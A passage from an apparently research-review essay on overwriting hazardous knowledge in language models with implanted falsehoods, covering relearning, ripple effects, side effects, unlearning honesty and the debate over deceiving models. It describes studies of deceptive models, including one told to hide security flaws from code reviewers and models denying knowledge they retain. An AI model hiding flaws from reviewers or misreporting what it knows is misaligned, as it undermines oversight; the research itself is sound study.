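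*Rethinking Benign Relearning* (2026) reports that finetuning on harmless data can bring back content a model had unlearned, and attributes this largely to syntax. *Understanding Empirical Unlearning with Combinatorial Interpretability* (2026) similarly found that networks trained on logical clauses could recover knowledge of an erased clause after further training on unrelated ones. One proposed explanation is that clauses share some internal features, so training on one also moves the weights for another back towards their original values.

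If this happened after SDF, a company that finetuned an overwritten model for an ordinary purpose could accidentally restore hazardous knowledge. Wang and colleagues found some evidence that this doesn't happen. They finetuned models with implanted falsehoods on examples of mathematical reasoning, and belief in the falsehoods did not decrease.

The mathematics may have had too little in common with the false documents to affect them. O'Brien and colleagues ran a broader test by finetuning their models on ordinary Wikipedia text. The filtered models gained no hazardous knowledge, but an unlearning method that scrambles a model's internal activity on dangerous subjects quickly stopped working. The same test on a model overwritten with SDF would show whether such training undoes the falsehoods as quickly. Even if the model still scored low on hazardous knowledge afterwards, training on some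 of the original facts might recover the rest.

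## Effects on related beliefs, unrelated answers and general ability

An overwritten model may also work out the original fact from other facts it has learned, without any retraining. True statements support one another, so a developer who changes one must either change others as well or leave the model with contradictions. Training on falsehoods can also affect answers to unrelated questions.

### The consequences of one false number

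Sound travels through air at about 340 metres per second. Suppose a developer trains a model on documents that give the speed as 170 metres per second, or 612 kilometres per hour. Airliners cruise at about 900 kilometres per hour, so if the documents were right, airliners would fly faster than sound and people below would regularly hear sonic booms.

The model could avoid this conclusion by accepting that airliners fly at only 550 kilometres per hour, but that would create another contradiction. London is about 5,600 kilometres from New York, so the flight would take ten hours instead of the six shown in timetables. Assuming a shorter distance between the cities would fit the timetables but contradict the maps.

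Probability theory gives an exact version of the problem. If statement A implies statement B, then

P(A) ≤ P(B),

because B is true whenever A is. Let A be "sound travels at 170 metres per second" and B be "a plane flying at 900 kilometres per hour is faster than sound". A model that gives A a probability of 90% should give B at least 90%. If training raises A to 90% but leaves B at 2%, the model's beliefs are *incoherent*. The developer can fix this only by raising B, which adds another falsehood, or by lowering A, which undoes the overwriting.

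The description of the false world used in SDF can specify only some of these consequences, and a model may invent the rest. In an example from Sutradhar and Roger, a small model had a prompt saying that Bill Gates founded Apple in Seattle in 1995. When a user pointed out that Apple's own history gives Cupertino and 1976, the model replied that Gates had stepped down as head of Microsoft two years before founding Apple, and that a rebranding in 2006 had caused the confusion. Both claims are false, and neither was in the prompt.

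That model had learned to accept facts from its prompt. Sutradhar and Roger also tested models trained by SDF on one falsehood each. Most of these models could not give a consistent account of the false world.

### Deriving the original fact again

The contradictions also give a model a way back to the truth. Suppose training has completely removed the figure of 340 metres per second but left the facts around it. The model may still know that thunder arrives about three seconds after lightning for each kilometre of distance, which gives 1,000 / 3, or about 333 metres per second. It may know that a plane at sea level breaks the sound barrier at about 1,225 kilometres per hour, which is 340 metres per second. Or it may know that a pipe open at both ends and about 39 centimetres long sounds the note A, at 440 vibrations per second. For such a pipe, the speed of sound is twice the length times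 the frequency:

v = 2Lf = 2 × 0.39 × 440 ≈ 343.

A developer would have to falsify all of these to close off the original. If a model has n independent routes to a fact and each works with probability q, the chance that at least one works is

1 − (1 − q)ⁿ.

If five independent routes each work 30% of the time, the chance that at least one works is 83%. Real routes are not independent, however, and the model has no reason to try them unless it first doubts the implanted figure.

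Deeb and Roger's standard allows no information about the right answer to remain in the weights. If only the thunder rule remained, the speed of sound would still not count as removed. Removing a well-connected fact by this standard therefore means removing related facts too, including many that are harmless and useful.

A capable model could in theory derive the original fact in this way, but no published experiment seems to have tested whether a model overwritten with SDF does so. The closest evidence suggests that it does not. The models that Slocum and colleagues tested seldom gave up a falsehood when reasoning for longer or facing contradictions, though those models were weaker reasoners than current ones.

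A direct test would start with a model that knew related facts but had never learned the original one. Researchers would teach the model a falsehood in place of the missing fact, ask it questions that require long calculations, and count how often it reached the true answer. Any success beyond guessing would have to come from deriving the truth from the related facts.

### Ripple effects after local edits

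Editing one fact in a language model can affect others, and researchers call these changes *ripple effects*. Some are desirable, because the model's answers should also reflect what follows from the new fact. Others damage facts that should have stayed the same.

Cohen, Biran and colleagues (2023) built the standard test of desirable effects on related beliefs in *Evaluating the Ripple Effects of Knowledge Editing in Language Models*. According to the survey *Memory in Large Language Models* (2025), their RippleEdits dataset contains about 5,000 edits, each with 10 to 15 questions about related facts. Models edited by changing their weights answered less than half of these questions correctly. Stating the new fact in the prompt worked better. Edits also carried over better when they concerned obscure subjects, which the survey attributes to models' weaker prior knowledge of them.

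Later work found the same weakness in a different type of model. *Knowledge Editing for Masked Diffusion Language Models* (2026) applied 100 RippleEdits changes about well-known subjects to two models that generate text by filling in blanks instead of adding one token at a time. Many edits failed at first. A correction to the editing method made more of them succeed, but among edits that worked both with and without it, the scores for logical consequences stayed at 0.33 in one model and 0.50 in the other. These scores come from small numbers of edits, but they suggest that an edit can succeed without changing what the model infers.

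This failure leaves in place the related true facts from which a model could derive the original fact. It seems less common after SDF, where Slocum and colleagues' models usually used the implanted fact in indirect tasks.

Undesirable ripple effects are harder to predict. *CLaRE-ty Amid Chaos* (2026) distinguishes changes to other facts about the same subject from changes to seemingly unrelated facts that the model represents in a similar way. Editing a person's birthplace, for example, might change the model's answers about that person's profession or about someone else. A developer who tested only facts about the overwritten subject could miss the changes to unrelated facts. The paper proposes to predict ripple effects by comparing the model's internal activity for pairs of facts.

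### Neighbouring and unrelated beliefs after SDF

One researcher used truth probes to look for both kinds of effect after SDF in Llama 3 models with 3 billion and 8 billion weights. The training documents supported one of three egregious falsehoods: the bad baking advice from earlier sections, the discovery of a new dwarf planet in 2024, or the claim that mathematical expressions give different results in different parts of the world.

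For each falsehood, the researcher wrote 20 statements that would be more likely if it were true, the opposites of those statements, and 20 unrelated control statements. For example, if there were a new dwarf planet, schools would probably have updated their science curricula. The table gives the average change in the probe's score, which runs from 0 (false) to 1 (true).

| Falsehood | Model size | Implanted statement | Its likely consequences | Their opposites |
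|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baking advice | 3 billion | +0.53 | +0.27 | −0.06 |
| Baking advice | 8 billion | +0.38 | −0.02 | −0.05 |
| Dwarf planet | 3 billion | +0.05 | +0.05 | 0 |
| Dwarf planet | 8 billion | +0.09 | −0.06 | −0.03 |
| Location-dependent mathematics | 3 billion | +0.21 | +0.10 | −0.22 |
| Location-dependent mathematics | 8 billion | +0.54 | +0.16 | −0.26 |

The dwarf planet says little, because the probe already rated that claim 0.94 in the smaller model and 0.85 in the larger one before training. For the other two, a simple rule shows how much the consequences ought to move. If R is the implanted statement and B a consequence, and the link between them stays the same, then

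change in P(B) = change in P(R) × [P(B | R) − P(B | not R)].

The smaller model's belief in the consequences of the implanted baking advice shifted about half as much as its belief in the advice itself. This is reasonable, because the advice makes those consequences more likely but does not guarantee them. The larger model's belief in the advice rose by 0.38, but its belief in the consequences did not change.

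If a statement becomes more likely, its opposite should become less likely by the same amount. In the smaller model, the probe's scores for the consequences of the baking advice rose by 0.27, but the scores for their opposites fell by only 0.06. These scores are not true probabilities, however, and in some pairs they did not add up to 1 even before training.

The false belief spread more consistently to related beliefs in the smaller model, but that model's scores for unrelated control statements also shifted more than the larger model's. This looks like a trade-off between changing all the beliefs that the falsehood affects and leaving unrelated ones unchanged, though two model sizes are too few to establish one.

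Well-established related beliefs changed too. The probe's scores for related statements moved more when they had started close to 0 or 1 than when they had started in the middle. Scores at the ends of the scale have more room to move inwards, but the control statements showed no such pattern, so the extra room is probably not the whole explanation.

Training on the falsehoods also made the models distinguish less sharply between plainly true statements, such as that the Great Wall is in China, and plainly false ones, such as that Shakespeare wrote *The Hunger Games*. In the 8-billion-parameter model, the gap between the two groups' average scores shrank from 0.88 to 0.67–0.78, mainly because true statements were scored as less true. In the smaller model, it shrank from 0.86 to 0.76–0.79, mostly because false statements were scored as more true.

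Learning falsehoods may damage a model's general sense of truth, but the evidence is mixed. Training the larger model on two sets of ordinary dialogues left the gap intact, which supports this explanation. But training on mathematical reasoning with no planted errors reduced the gap to 0.75, about as much as the falsehoods did. A better control would be synthetic documents in the same style as the false ones that give correct baking advice.

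*Understanding LLM generalization through fine-tuning* (2026) found that documents had a narrower effect. After SDF on factory farming, the gig economy or unnecessary medical diagnoses, models changed their attitude on closely related questions, but not on loosely related ones or in practical tasks. Training on conversations that expressed liberal or conservative opinions did carry over to a practical task. Slocum and colleagues measured something different, so their results do not necessarily conflict with these. Code for a smart oven has to include a baking temperature, so a false one changes the code. Information about factory farming does not by itself determine how a model should behave.

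The form of the training text may matter too. *From Style to Facts*, a study of Google's Gemini 1.5 models, found that the models generalised much better from facts presented as questions and answers than from facts presented in articles, and that numbers could be harder to retain than categories. But Slocum and colleagues found that synthetic conversations worked about as well as documents, provided the model learned to predict both the user's side and its own.

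### False facts in unrelated answers

An implanted fact can also appear in answers to logically unrelated questions. In *Learning and Unlearning of Fabricated Knowledge in Language Models*, Sun, Miller and colleagues (2024) trained Google's PaLM-8B on absurd claims while also finetuning it on ordinary instructions. One claim was that mammals come from Uranus and arrived on Earth 79 million years ago. Afterwards the model also gave "79" when it completed sentences about how fast mammals run, how far they travelled and how much DNA they have.

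Sun and colleagues call this *priming*, after the psychological effect in which exposure to something influences a later response. To test whether the falsehood mattered or only the repeated words, they wrote two other versions of each claim. One, called "mundane", used the same unusual words in sensible statements, and the other scrambled the words of the false claim. Both caused significantly less priming than the false claim.

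Conflict with existing knowledge therefore seems to contribute to the effect. Surprise alone cannot explain it, because a jumbled sentence is also hard to predict. But the evidence comes from only five claims and a few sentence openings in the published priming test. The claims were also far more absurd than any a developer would choose for overwriting. A plausible falsehood about a technical quantity may behave more like the mundane versions.

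After 200 differently worded presentations of the false claims, the model could still predict many of their key words 10,000 training steps later, with no further exposure to the claims. Even after ten presentations, it retained some of the words. These figures measure recall of the claims, and Sun and colleagues did not report how long the priming lasted.

They also found a way to keep a model from learning such claims. Every 500 training steps, they kept the largest 15% of the weight changes and reversed the rest. The model still learned its ordinary task, but its recall of the false claim fell almost to zero. This works when a few false texts are scattered through other training data. It would not help a developer who wants the model to keep the falsehood without its side effects.

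### Unprompted mentions

The simplest form of SDF makes a model bring up the implanted subject too often. Slocum and colleagues trained a model on a false account in which Relyvrio, a drug for the nerve disease ALS, had excellent trial results and won unanimous approval. When asked for help with a novel about a pharmaceutical salesperson, the model wrote a scene in which a character reviews those results. It also cited the drug when asked how to choose a career in healthcare policy.

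Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025), in *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences*, attribute this tendency to overfitting. Every synthetic document concerns the same subject, so the model can predict them better by always leaning towards that subject. The researchers tested this by finding the average difference d between the trained and original models' activations on unrelated text, then undoing the change in that direction only:

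h′ = Ph₀ + (I − P)h₁.

Here h₀ and h₁ are the activations of the original and trained models, P keeps only the part along d, and I − P keeps the rest. Without the bias, all three tested models became worse at predicting the synthetic documents. Two became better at predicting ordinary web text, and the result for the third was unclear.

The bias does not depend on the training data being false. Minder and colleagues found similar traces in models trained to play a word-guessing game and in one trained on lists of numbers that gave it a preference for cats. The remedy is therefore to make the training less narrow. Adding one web page for every ten synthetic documents weakened the traces considerably, and adding two pages per document nearly removed them. In one small Llama model, however, the added pages also weakened belief in the falsehood.

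Slocum and colleagues found that web text worked best together with the tag they put before each synthetic document. Without the web text, the models mentioned the subject unprompted more often. Training the model to predict the tag itself reduced belief in the falsehood. Even with both the web text and the tag, the models mentioned the subject slightly more often than the original model did.

Apollo Research had the opposite problem. Its models could recall an implanted fact when asked but often ignored it in practical tasks, so its researchers dropped the tag and, in some experiments, the web text. A developer who overwrites hazardous knowledge needs the falsehood to appear in every relevant answer and no others, but changing these settings makes it more common in both kinds of answer or less common in both.

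The synthetic documents can also teach things that nobody intended. Apollo's researchers once found that the name "Sarah Chen" appeared 439,000 times in their data because the model writing the documents kept reusing it. They added random names and a list of patterns to avoid.

### Invented names and general ability

Sutradhar and Roger found a less obvious side effect. They asked models whether various things were real or fictional and compared the probabilities of the two words:

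p = P(real) / [P(real) + P(fictional)].

The original Qwen3-8B assigned an average probability of 0.8% to invented things being real, such as the mineral "orrenite" and the "Ondari River". After SDF on a single false fact, the average across 25 models was 34.3%. The probability for famous fictional names such as Hogwarts rose only from 0.2% to 6.3%, and the models still assigned high probabilities to real things.

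The models had apparently become more likely to accept unfamiliar names in general. The version trained to take facts from its prompt gave the invented names only 11.6%, perhaps because its training covered about 1,000 facts, some of them true, and included ordinary conversations. Confident text about any unfamiliar subject might have the same effect, so it is hard to tell whether falsehood caused the change without a comparison model trained on true documents about obscure things.

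These effects did not appear in ordinary tests of ability, where scores on general knowledge, graduate-level science and school mathematics stayed within the margin of error. Similarly, Wang and colleagues' overwritten models kept their chemistry scores while becoming slightly less safe.

Other training runs did more damage. Apollo found that 2–10% of responses from gpt-oss-120b, an open model from OpenAI, trailed off into random tokens or text resembling a web document. The model seemed to have lost the ability to end its turn, since the synthetic documents are not conversations. Kimi K2.5 had almost no such failures. Apollo's models also lost some accuracy on tests of knowledge and instruction following. In a reply to Apollo's account, another team reported no loss of ability when it trained a model on the documents and then on conversations.

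### Costs that better training can remove

A harmful side effect is due to the falsehood itself only if the same training on true text would not cause it. Few of the experiments included training on true text for comparison.

| Cost | Does it occur without a falsehood? | Did better training reduce it? |
|---|---|---|
| Unprompted mentions | Similar traces follow other narrow training | Yes, with web text and a document tag |
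| Garbled responses and lower test scores | Probably, since the text format seems to cause them | Yes, in one team's report, with conversations afterwards |
| Accepting invented names | Unknown | Perhaps, with more varied training |
| Blurring of true and false statements | Yes after mathematics, no after dialogue | Unknown |
| Priming | Yes, but much less | Unknown |
| Contradictions with related facts | Not from the training text itself | Only by adding further falsehoods |

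Experiments give stronger evidence for priming than for any other side effect of a conflict with what the model knows. The contradictions follow from logic, so no experiment is needed to establish them. More varied documents can make a model apply a false speed of sound consistently, but the model will then also be wrong about aircraft, thunder and organ pipes. A developer can limit these errors by choosing a false detail on which little else depends, which also leaves fewer true facts from which the model could work out the original detail.

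## Costs to truthfulness toward users and toward the model

A false detail does the least damage to a model's other answers when little else depends on it, but that also makes it the hardest kind for a reader to catch. Someone who asks about it for a legitimate reason will probably believe the answer. Whether the model is lying to that person depends on whether it still retains the original fact.

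### False beliefs and lies

A lie is usually a statement that the speaker believes to be false and makes in order to mislead. Hu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs Deceive Unintentionally*, turn this into something they can test. They ask a model a plain question and take its answer as its belief, b. Then they ask again in a situation that gives the model a reason to say something else, such as the job of reassuring customers about a product that contains harmful substances. The model is dishonest if

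M(x) = b but M(x′) ≠ b,

where M(x) is its answer to the plain question and M(x′) its answer under pressure. In a second version the model reasons before it answers, and it is deceptive if the reasoning agrees with b but the answer does not.

By this definition, a model that has lost the original fact is not lying when it gives the implanted falsehood. It outputs 450°F in every context because it has no other figure. The developer, who knows the true figure, is still misleading the user through the model.

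If the original fact still influences the model, whether a false answer is a lie depends on how the fact influences it. The model can't use a fact that only retraining can bring back, so its false answer is still an honest mistake. The models that learned the false law of gravity are a harder case, because they used the law in calculations but rejected it when asked to criticise it. They resemble a person who repeats a claim they would reject if they thought about it. To be lying, such a model would have to treat the true law as true while stating the false one in order to mislead. A model that said 450°F but planned a bakery around 350°F would come closer to a lie, though its statement and its plan might draw on different knowledge.

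Hu and colleagues' test works poorly on such divided models. It would record the false law as the gravity model's belief, because the model gives that law when asked plainly. If pressure led the model to give the true law, the test would count that true answer as dishonest.

An experiment by Wang and colleagues suggests that a model can rely on a claim it would reject, without using that claim to mislead anyone. They trained a model on the falsehood that human reviewers skip any code marked with an "ignore" comment, then instructed it to hide security flaws in the code it wrote. The model almost always recognised the claim as false when shown it alongside the true account. Yet it sometimes added the comments, which could have helped reviewers find the flaws. A model only reciting the claim for an audience would have had no reason to act on it. Stating the claim in the prompt had the same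 effect, so the result is not specific to SDF.

Overwritten models keep asserting plausible falsehoods when challenged, and truth probes usually classify those falsehoods as true, so "false belief" seems a better description than "lying". The models' beliefs about the least plausible falsehoods are inconsistent, but no experiment has shown that the models lie about them.

A false belief is not necessarily safer for the user. If a doctor doubted an answer and asked the model whether it was sure, the model might defend the falsehood, as Slocum and colleagues' models often did in debate.

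### Who receives the false answer

The overwritten models in Wang and colleagues' trial still refused direct requests, so most people who made one would not have received a falsehood. People are more likely to be misled when they ask questions that the model does answer. A doctor might ask how soon the symptoms of a poisoning appear, a laboratory safety officer might ask which chemicals to keep apart, and a student might ask why a reaction is dangerous. The answers can depend on the same facts that an attacker needs. Researchers who work on the hazardous subject would be even more likely to be misled if a developer relaxed the refusals for them but gave them the same overwritten model.

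*Unlearners Can Lie* (Gu, Du and colleagues, 2026) reports that after researchers applied the unlearning method RMU to a model, it described the painkiller Vioxx with invented facts. Vioxx was withdrawn from the market because of severe risks to the heart and circulation, and a patient could easily ask about such a drug. RMU produced the falsehood by accident, whereas overwriting would produce one by design and repeat it consistently.

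There is little evidence on how often overwriting would mislead such people. Apart from preliminary checks, Wang and colleagues report mainly that the college chemistry score did not fall. That test has only 100 questions, so it could miss a drop of a few points. It also covers general chemistry, so few of its questions are likely to involve the toxin or drug that the researchers overwrote.

Even a rare error could matter. If people asked a million legitimate questions a month that touched on an overwritten subject, and the training corrupted 0.1% of the answers, the model would give 1,000 false answers a month, perhaps none of them to an attacker. A more useful test would collect questions that poison centres and safety officers receive, put them to the model before and after overwriting, and have specialists mark the errors that could hurt someone.

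### Catalogues and cross-checks

Fabien Roger has suggested that people might catalogue the falsehoods a developer implants. They could also sample many answers and filter them using an outside source. The consistency that makes SDF effective would make cataloguing easier, because if a model gives everyone the same false figure, one person who spots the error can record it for everyone else.

Suppose a developer implants ten falsehoods and any one person has a 10% chance of spotting each. A person working alone would find all ten about once in ten billion attempts. If n people pool what they find, the chance that they find all ten is

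[1 − (1 − 0.1)ⁿ]¹⁰,

which is about 95% for 50 people. This is too favourable to the group, since some falsehoods will be hard for everyone. A list of errors is also not a list of correct answers, except where the developer has reversed yes-or-no facts.

Checking the model's answers requires a reliable source, and an attacker who has one needs the model less. Overwriting should therefore protect best where details are hard to find elsewhere. A doctor or safety officer would also struggle to check those details, so the risk to legitimate users tends to rise with the protection.

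### Training a model to say it does not know

If the model admitted ignorance, the doctor could look elsewhere. Gu and colleagues include this admission in their definition of honest unlearning. The model should lose the targeted knowledge, acknowledge the loss consistently, and keep its abilities and honesty on everything it is meant to retain. An answer about the targeted subject is dishonest if the model confidently reconstructs the missing knowledge, fabricates an explanation or a substitute, or admits ignorance but abandons that position when asked again.

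This definition is broader than Hu and colleagues' because it counts a fabricated substitute as dishonest even if the model has no contrary belief, so it rules out overwriting altogether. Gu and colleagues argue that plausible substitutes mislead users more than open uncertainty does, but they did not test a method that implants such substitutes. They also argue that these methods depend on replacing particular names and do not extend naturally to broad subjects. That objection is weaker against SDF, which researchers have used to implant whole accounts of laws, events and procedures.

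The researchers tested nine unlearning methods on models with 7 or 8 billion weights, using the biology part of the WMDP benchmark, and none met the full standard. In one test, they asked the models 1,200 open questions and counted how often each model declined to answer or said it did not know. They then asked the model whether it was really sure it did not know, and counted how often it stood by its response.

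| Treatment | Declined at first | Still declined when asked again |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1.9% | 1.5% |
| RMU | 1.4% | 0.2% |
| ME+GD, which makes predictions more uncertain | 3.6% | 3.1% |
| BLUR, a variant of RMU | 8.8% | 6.6% |
| RMU, then training to say "I don't know" | 63.4% | 26.2% |
| RMU, then ReVa | 60.9% | 45.4% |
| BLUR, then ReVa | 64.3% | 63.0% |

After RMU, the model could no longer answer correctly but still tried to, so it usually made something up. A model trained only to say "I don't know" often declined open questions but still picked many correct answers in multiple-choice tests. Of the models discussed here, this one comes closest to lying, because it denies having knowledge that it can still use.

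Models trained with methods based on gradient ascent often chose option E on multiple-choice questions when it read "I don't know", which at first made the methods seem to do well. The models also chose option E when the researchers changed its text to "I like the weather in California." When the extra option could appear in any position, a model treated with NPO chose "I don't know" 19.2% of the time and the remark about the weather 17.7% of the time; random guessing among five options would give 20%.

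ReVa is Gu and colleagues' own method, and it starts from a model that has already been through RMU or BLUR. They take 20 prompts that the model declines and extract a direction r in its internal activity that is typical of declining. They then train the model to reduce the average of

‖h − cr‖²,

where h is the activity for a token of hazardous text and c sets the strength. RMU uses the same formula with a random direction, which may be why its output on the subject is so arbitrary. ReVa took about six minutes on two graphics processors, compared with three and a half hours for the ordinary "I don't know" training.

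The results are promising but incomplete. Even with the best version, answers to more than a third of the open-ended questions did not acknowledge a lack of knowledge. On multiple-choice questions, the RMU model with ReVa selected "I don't know" only 7.2% of the time, slightly less often than the model with RMU alone.

The admission may also be untrue. Deeb and Roger's retraining test recovered most of the hidden facts after RMU, and Gu and colleagues did not study how retraining affects their models. A ReVa model could therefore deny knowing a fact that its weights still contain. The denial seems fair if no prompt can elicit the fact, but if some prompts can, the case is much like that of the model that declined open questions but passed the multiple-choice test.

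An attacker who is told "I don't know" also learns that the attempt has failed, so the developer loses the decoy. Admitting ignorance is clearly better for legitimate users than giving them a false answer. Whether it also works better against attackers depends on how many would believe a false answer and stop there, which no study discussed here has measured.

### Whether wrong answers make a model less honest

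Overwriting might also affect a model's honesty on subjects the developer did not overwrite. Hu and colleagues tested a related possibility by finetuning Llama 3.1 8B on code, mathematical solutions or medical advice. Each dataset had correct, subtly wrong and severely wrong versions.

One test measured honesty by giving the model facts in the prompt and then a reason to contradict them. The model scored 56.9 after training on correct mathematics and 34.3 after training on wrong mathematics. The corresponding scores for correct and wrong medical advice were 55.1 and 38.0. On a separate set of questions about disinformation, training on insecure code lowered the score from 71.2 to 36.8, but training on wrong mathematics raised it.

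A second benchmark measures how often the final answer departs from the model's belief. The original model did this in 26.9% of cases.

| Training data | Correct | Subtly wrong | Severely wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Code | 24.7% | 31.6% | 26.8% |
| Mathematics | 24.0% | 24.3% | 31.1% |
| Medical advice | 22.2% | 29.4% | 34.5% |

The subtle column is the most relevant to overwriting, and its results are mixed. The percentages are consistent with a benchmark of about 180 questions. If the benchmark is that size, the 12-point rise after severely wrong medical advice is unlikely to be due to chance, but several of the smaller differences could be.

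Small amounts of wrong data sometimes had a large effect. Hu and colleagues mixed wrong medical answers into ordinary instruction data. At a ratio of 1%, Qwen2.5-7B's honesty score was 25% lower than the untrained model's, while Llama's fell by only 8%. On the deception benchmark, Llama showed no clear increase until the ratio reached 30%. Qwen's rate rose from 18.9% to 22.8% at a ratio of 2%, but on 180 questions that would be only seven more deceptive answers. A later report from the same laboratory, *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2026), also found that 1–5% of wrong samples could cause substantial dishonesty, and that smaller proportions caused less.

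These results may not carry over to SDF. Hu and colleagues' examples show an assistant giving a user a bad answer, so a model trained on them could learn to act as an assistant that misleads people. Synthetic documents contain no such assistant, and they are meant to change what the model believes rather than train it to answer against its beliefs. However, the misalignment reported in *Knowingly Wrong* did follow training on false facts.

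The direct experiment would be to overwrite a hazardous subject with SDF, run Hu and colleagues' tests on unrelated subjects, and compare the results with those of a control model trained on true documents in the same style. Ordinary ability tests could not replace this experiment, because scores on general knowledge, mathematics and programming stayed roughly level in Hu and colleagues' mixed-data experiments even where honesty fell.

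### Kulveit and Marks on trust

The AI safety researcher Jan Kulveit objected to SDF soon after Wang and colleagues published their study. He argued that deliberately misleading models creates an adversarial relationship, makes them more paranoid and distressed, and is brittle. He compared an overwritten model to a party member in Soviet Russia who learns the claims in *Pravda* and repeats them on the right occasions, perhaps without believing them.

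Sam Marks, a co-author of the study, accepted the first two objections for widely deployed models but not for research. He thought disclosure would remove most of the harm. He gave the example of a virology professor who announces on the first day that the course contains some false information, included so that students who try to misuse the material are more likely to fail or be caught. Marks expected most people to find this acceptable and to keep trusting the professor about other things. He was less persuaded that the beliefs are brittle, because models still give the implanted answers when they are told about the training and try to answer truthfully.

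Kulveit doubted that developers can keep research and deployment apart. A good experiment has to look like real use. If disclosure lets the model tell them apart, it spoils the experiment, and if it doesn't, distrust the model learns in one setting may spread to the other. There is some evidence that research can affect models outside the experiments, since an early version of one of Anthropic's models sometimes repeated details from fictional scenarios in the company's earlier research, including a chicken producer that had supposedly been involved in its training.

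Marks replied that deployed models matter more because there are more copies of them and because developers may one day need such models to believe a promise. For example, a developer might offer a model something in return for revealing that its goals differ from the intended ones. If the model values the offer at V and what it would lose by accepting at C, it has reason to accept only if it thinks the probability that the developer will keep its promise is above C/V. Even an offer worth twice what the model would lose would not be enough if the model thinks the developer is more likely than not to break its word. Roger has similarly argued that teaching models falsehoods could make it harder to commit credibly to paying them.

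Marks conceded that researchers already lie to models routinely in tests, and that deployed models may suspect they are being tested. He called it risky to promise honesty to one group while lying freely to a similar group when the line between them is unclear.

Kulveit's central argument was that lying to models in finetuning corrupts the channel they have most reason to trust. Models already encounter lies and spam in pretraining and in users' messages, but finetuning data is curated and is the closest thing they have to direct instruction from the developer. Disclosing the lie confirms to them that the channel is unreliable. Kulveit noted that AI models had written most of the passage making this argument, and he took this as a sign that current AI characters broadly "want" trusted communication with developers. However, a model's fluent argument for a position is weak evidence that it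 has such a preference.

Models also may not treat finetuning as a separate channel, since SDF imitates pretraining. Marks asked whether Kulveit would object as strongly if the same documents went into pretraining, and whether disclosing only the false virology textbooks would reduce trust on other subjects. The second question can be tested, and the answer could differ between models.

Existing results show little sign of general suspicion. Learning about SDF did not make Slocum and colleagues' model harder to overwrite, and Sutradhar and Roger's small models became more credulous about unfamiliar names. But neither experiment measured trust in a developer's promises, and a more capable model might draw conclusions that these did not.

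### Disclosure and Negation Neglect

Wang and colleagues themselves advise caution about using SDF outside research. They say it is an open question whether language models have preferences that deserve moral weight, but note that current models often express discomfort at the idea of being taught falsehoods. They also worry that models that expect such training may come to trust people less. They recommend that a developer who uses SDF on a widely deployed model tell the model and announce the decision publicly. Neither disclosure has to identify the false facts.

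Because of Negation Neglect, a developer cannot disclose the falsehoods by labelling the documents that contain them. Negation Neglect is less clearly a problem for a separate statement, such as "this model's training included false documents about virology", because that is a true, positive claim that a model could learn like any other fact.

A model that has been told some of its virology is false might report this correctly, yet still answer the next virology question with complete confidence. Even the warnings that Slocum and colleagues put in the prompt hardly reduced belief in the falsehoods. A general disclosure might therefore leave the protection intact, which suits the developer. But it would do little for a doctor unless the model repeated it when answering, and then an attacker would see it too.

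The wording of a disclosure may matter. In a small finetuning experiment, gabeorosan, a pseudonymous researcher, found that a flat statement that a document was false had little effect on models' belief in it. Framings of roughly the same length that attributed the document to a known fiction writer, or had a credible expert dispute it, reduced belief significantly. These framings probably resemble how ordinary text marks something as untrue. Attaching them to the false documents would defeat the purpose of overwriting, but similar wording might help in a separate disclosure register.

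A developer could also disclose the training in the system prompt, though anyone who runs published weights can omit the disclosure. Whichever method the developer chose, a test would have to check whether the model can recognize that it had this training, whether it can name the subject, and whether it has become less likely to accept the developer's other statements. No published study appears to have tested all three.

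### What Anthropic has promised its models

Wang, Marks and most of their co-authors worked at Anthropic, which has since published *Claude's Constitution* (2026), a statement of how it wants its models to behave and what it owes them. In it, the company commits to "tell Claude the things it needs to know about its situation" and to explain its reasoning instead of only giving orders. Anthropic writes that it cares about being honest with Claude but is still working out how to balance this against other needs, such as testing Claude in artificial scenarios that would be dangerous or impossible to create for real. It hopes at least to help Claude "trust us when it counts".

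These passages neither forbid overwriting nor clearly permit it. An implanted fact misleads a model in every later conversation on the subject, not just for the length of an experiment, as a test scenario does. If a general warning is enough, the kind of disclosure Wang and colleagues recommend would fit the promise to tell Claude what it needs to know. Undisclosed overwriting would be hard to reconcile with the stated aim of trusted communication in both directions.

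Anthropic says in its online introduction to *Claude's Constitution* that it aims to make all its training consistent with the document. However, it wrote the document for its mainline, general-access models, and says that some models for specialised uses do not fully fit it. Overwriting hazardous knowledge with falsehoods in a mainline model would therefore fall under a published commitment to honesty, but it is less certain whether that commitment covers specialised models.
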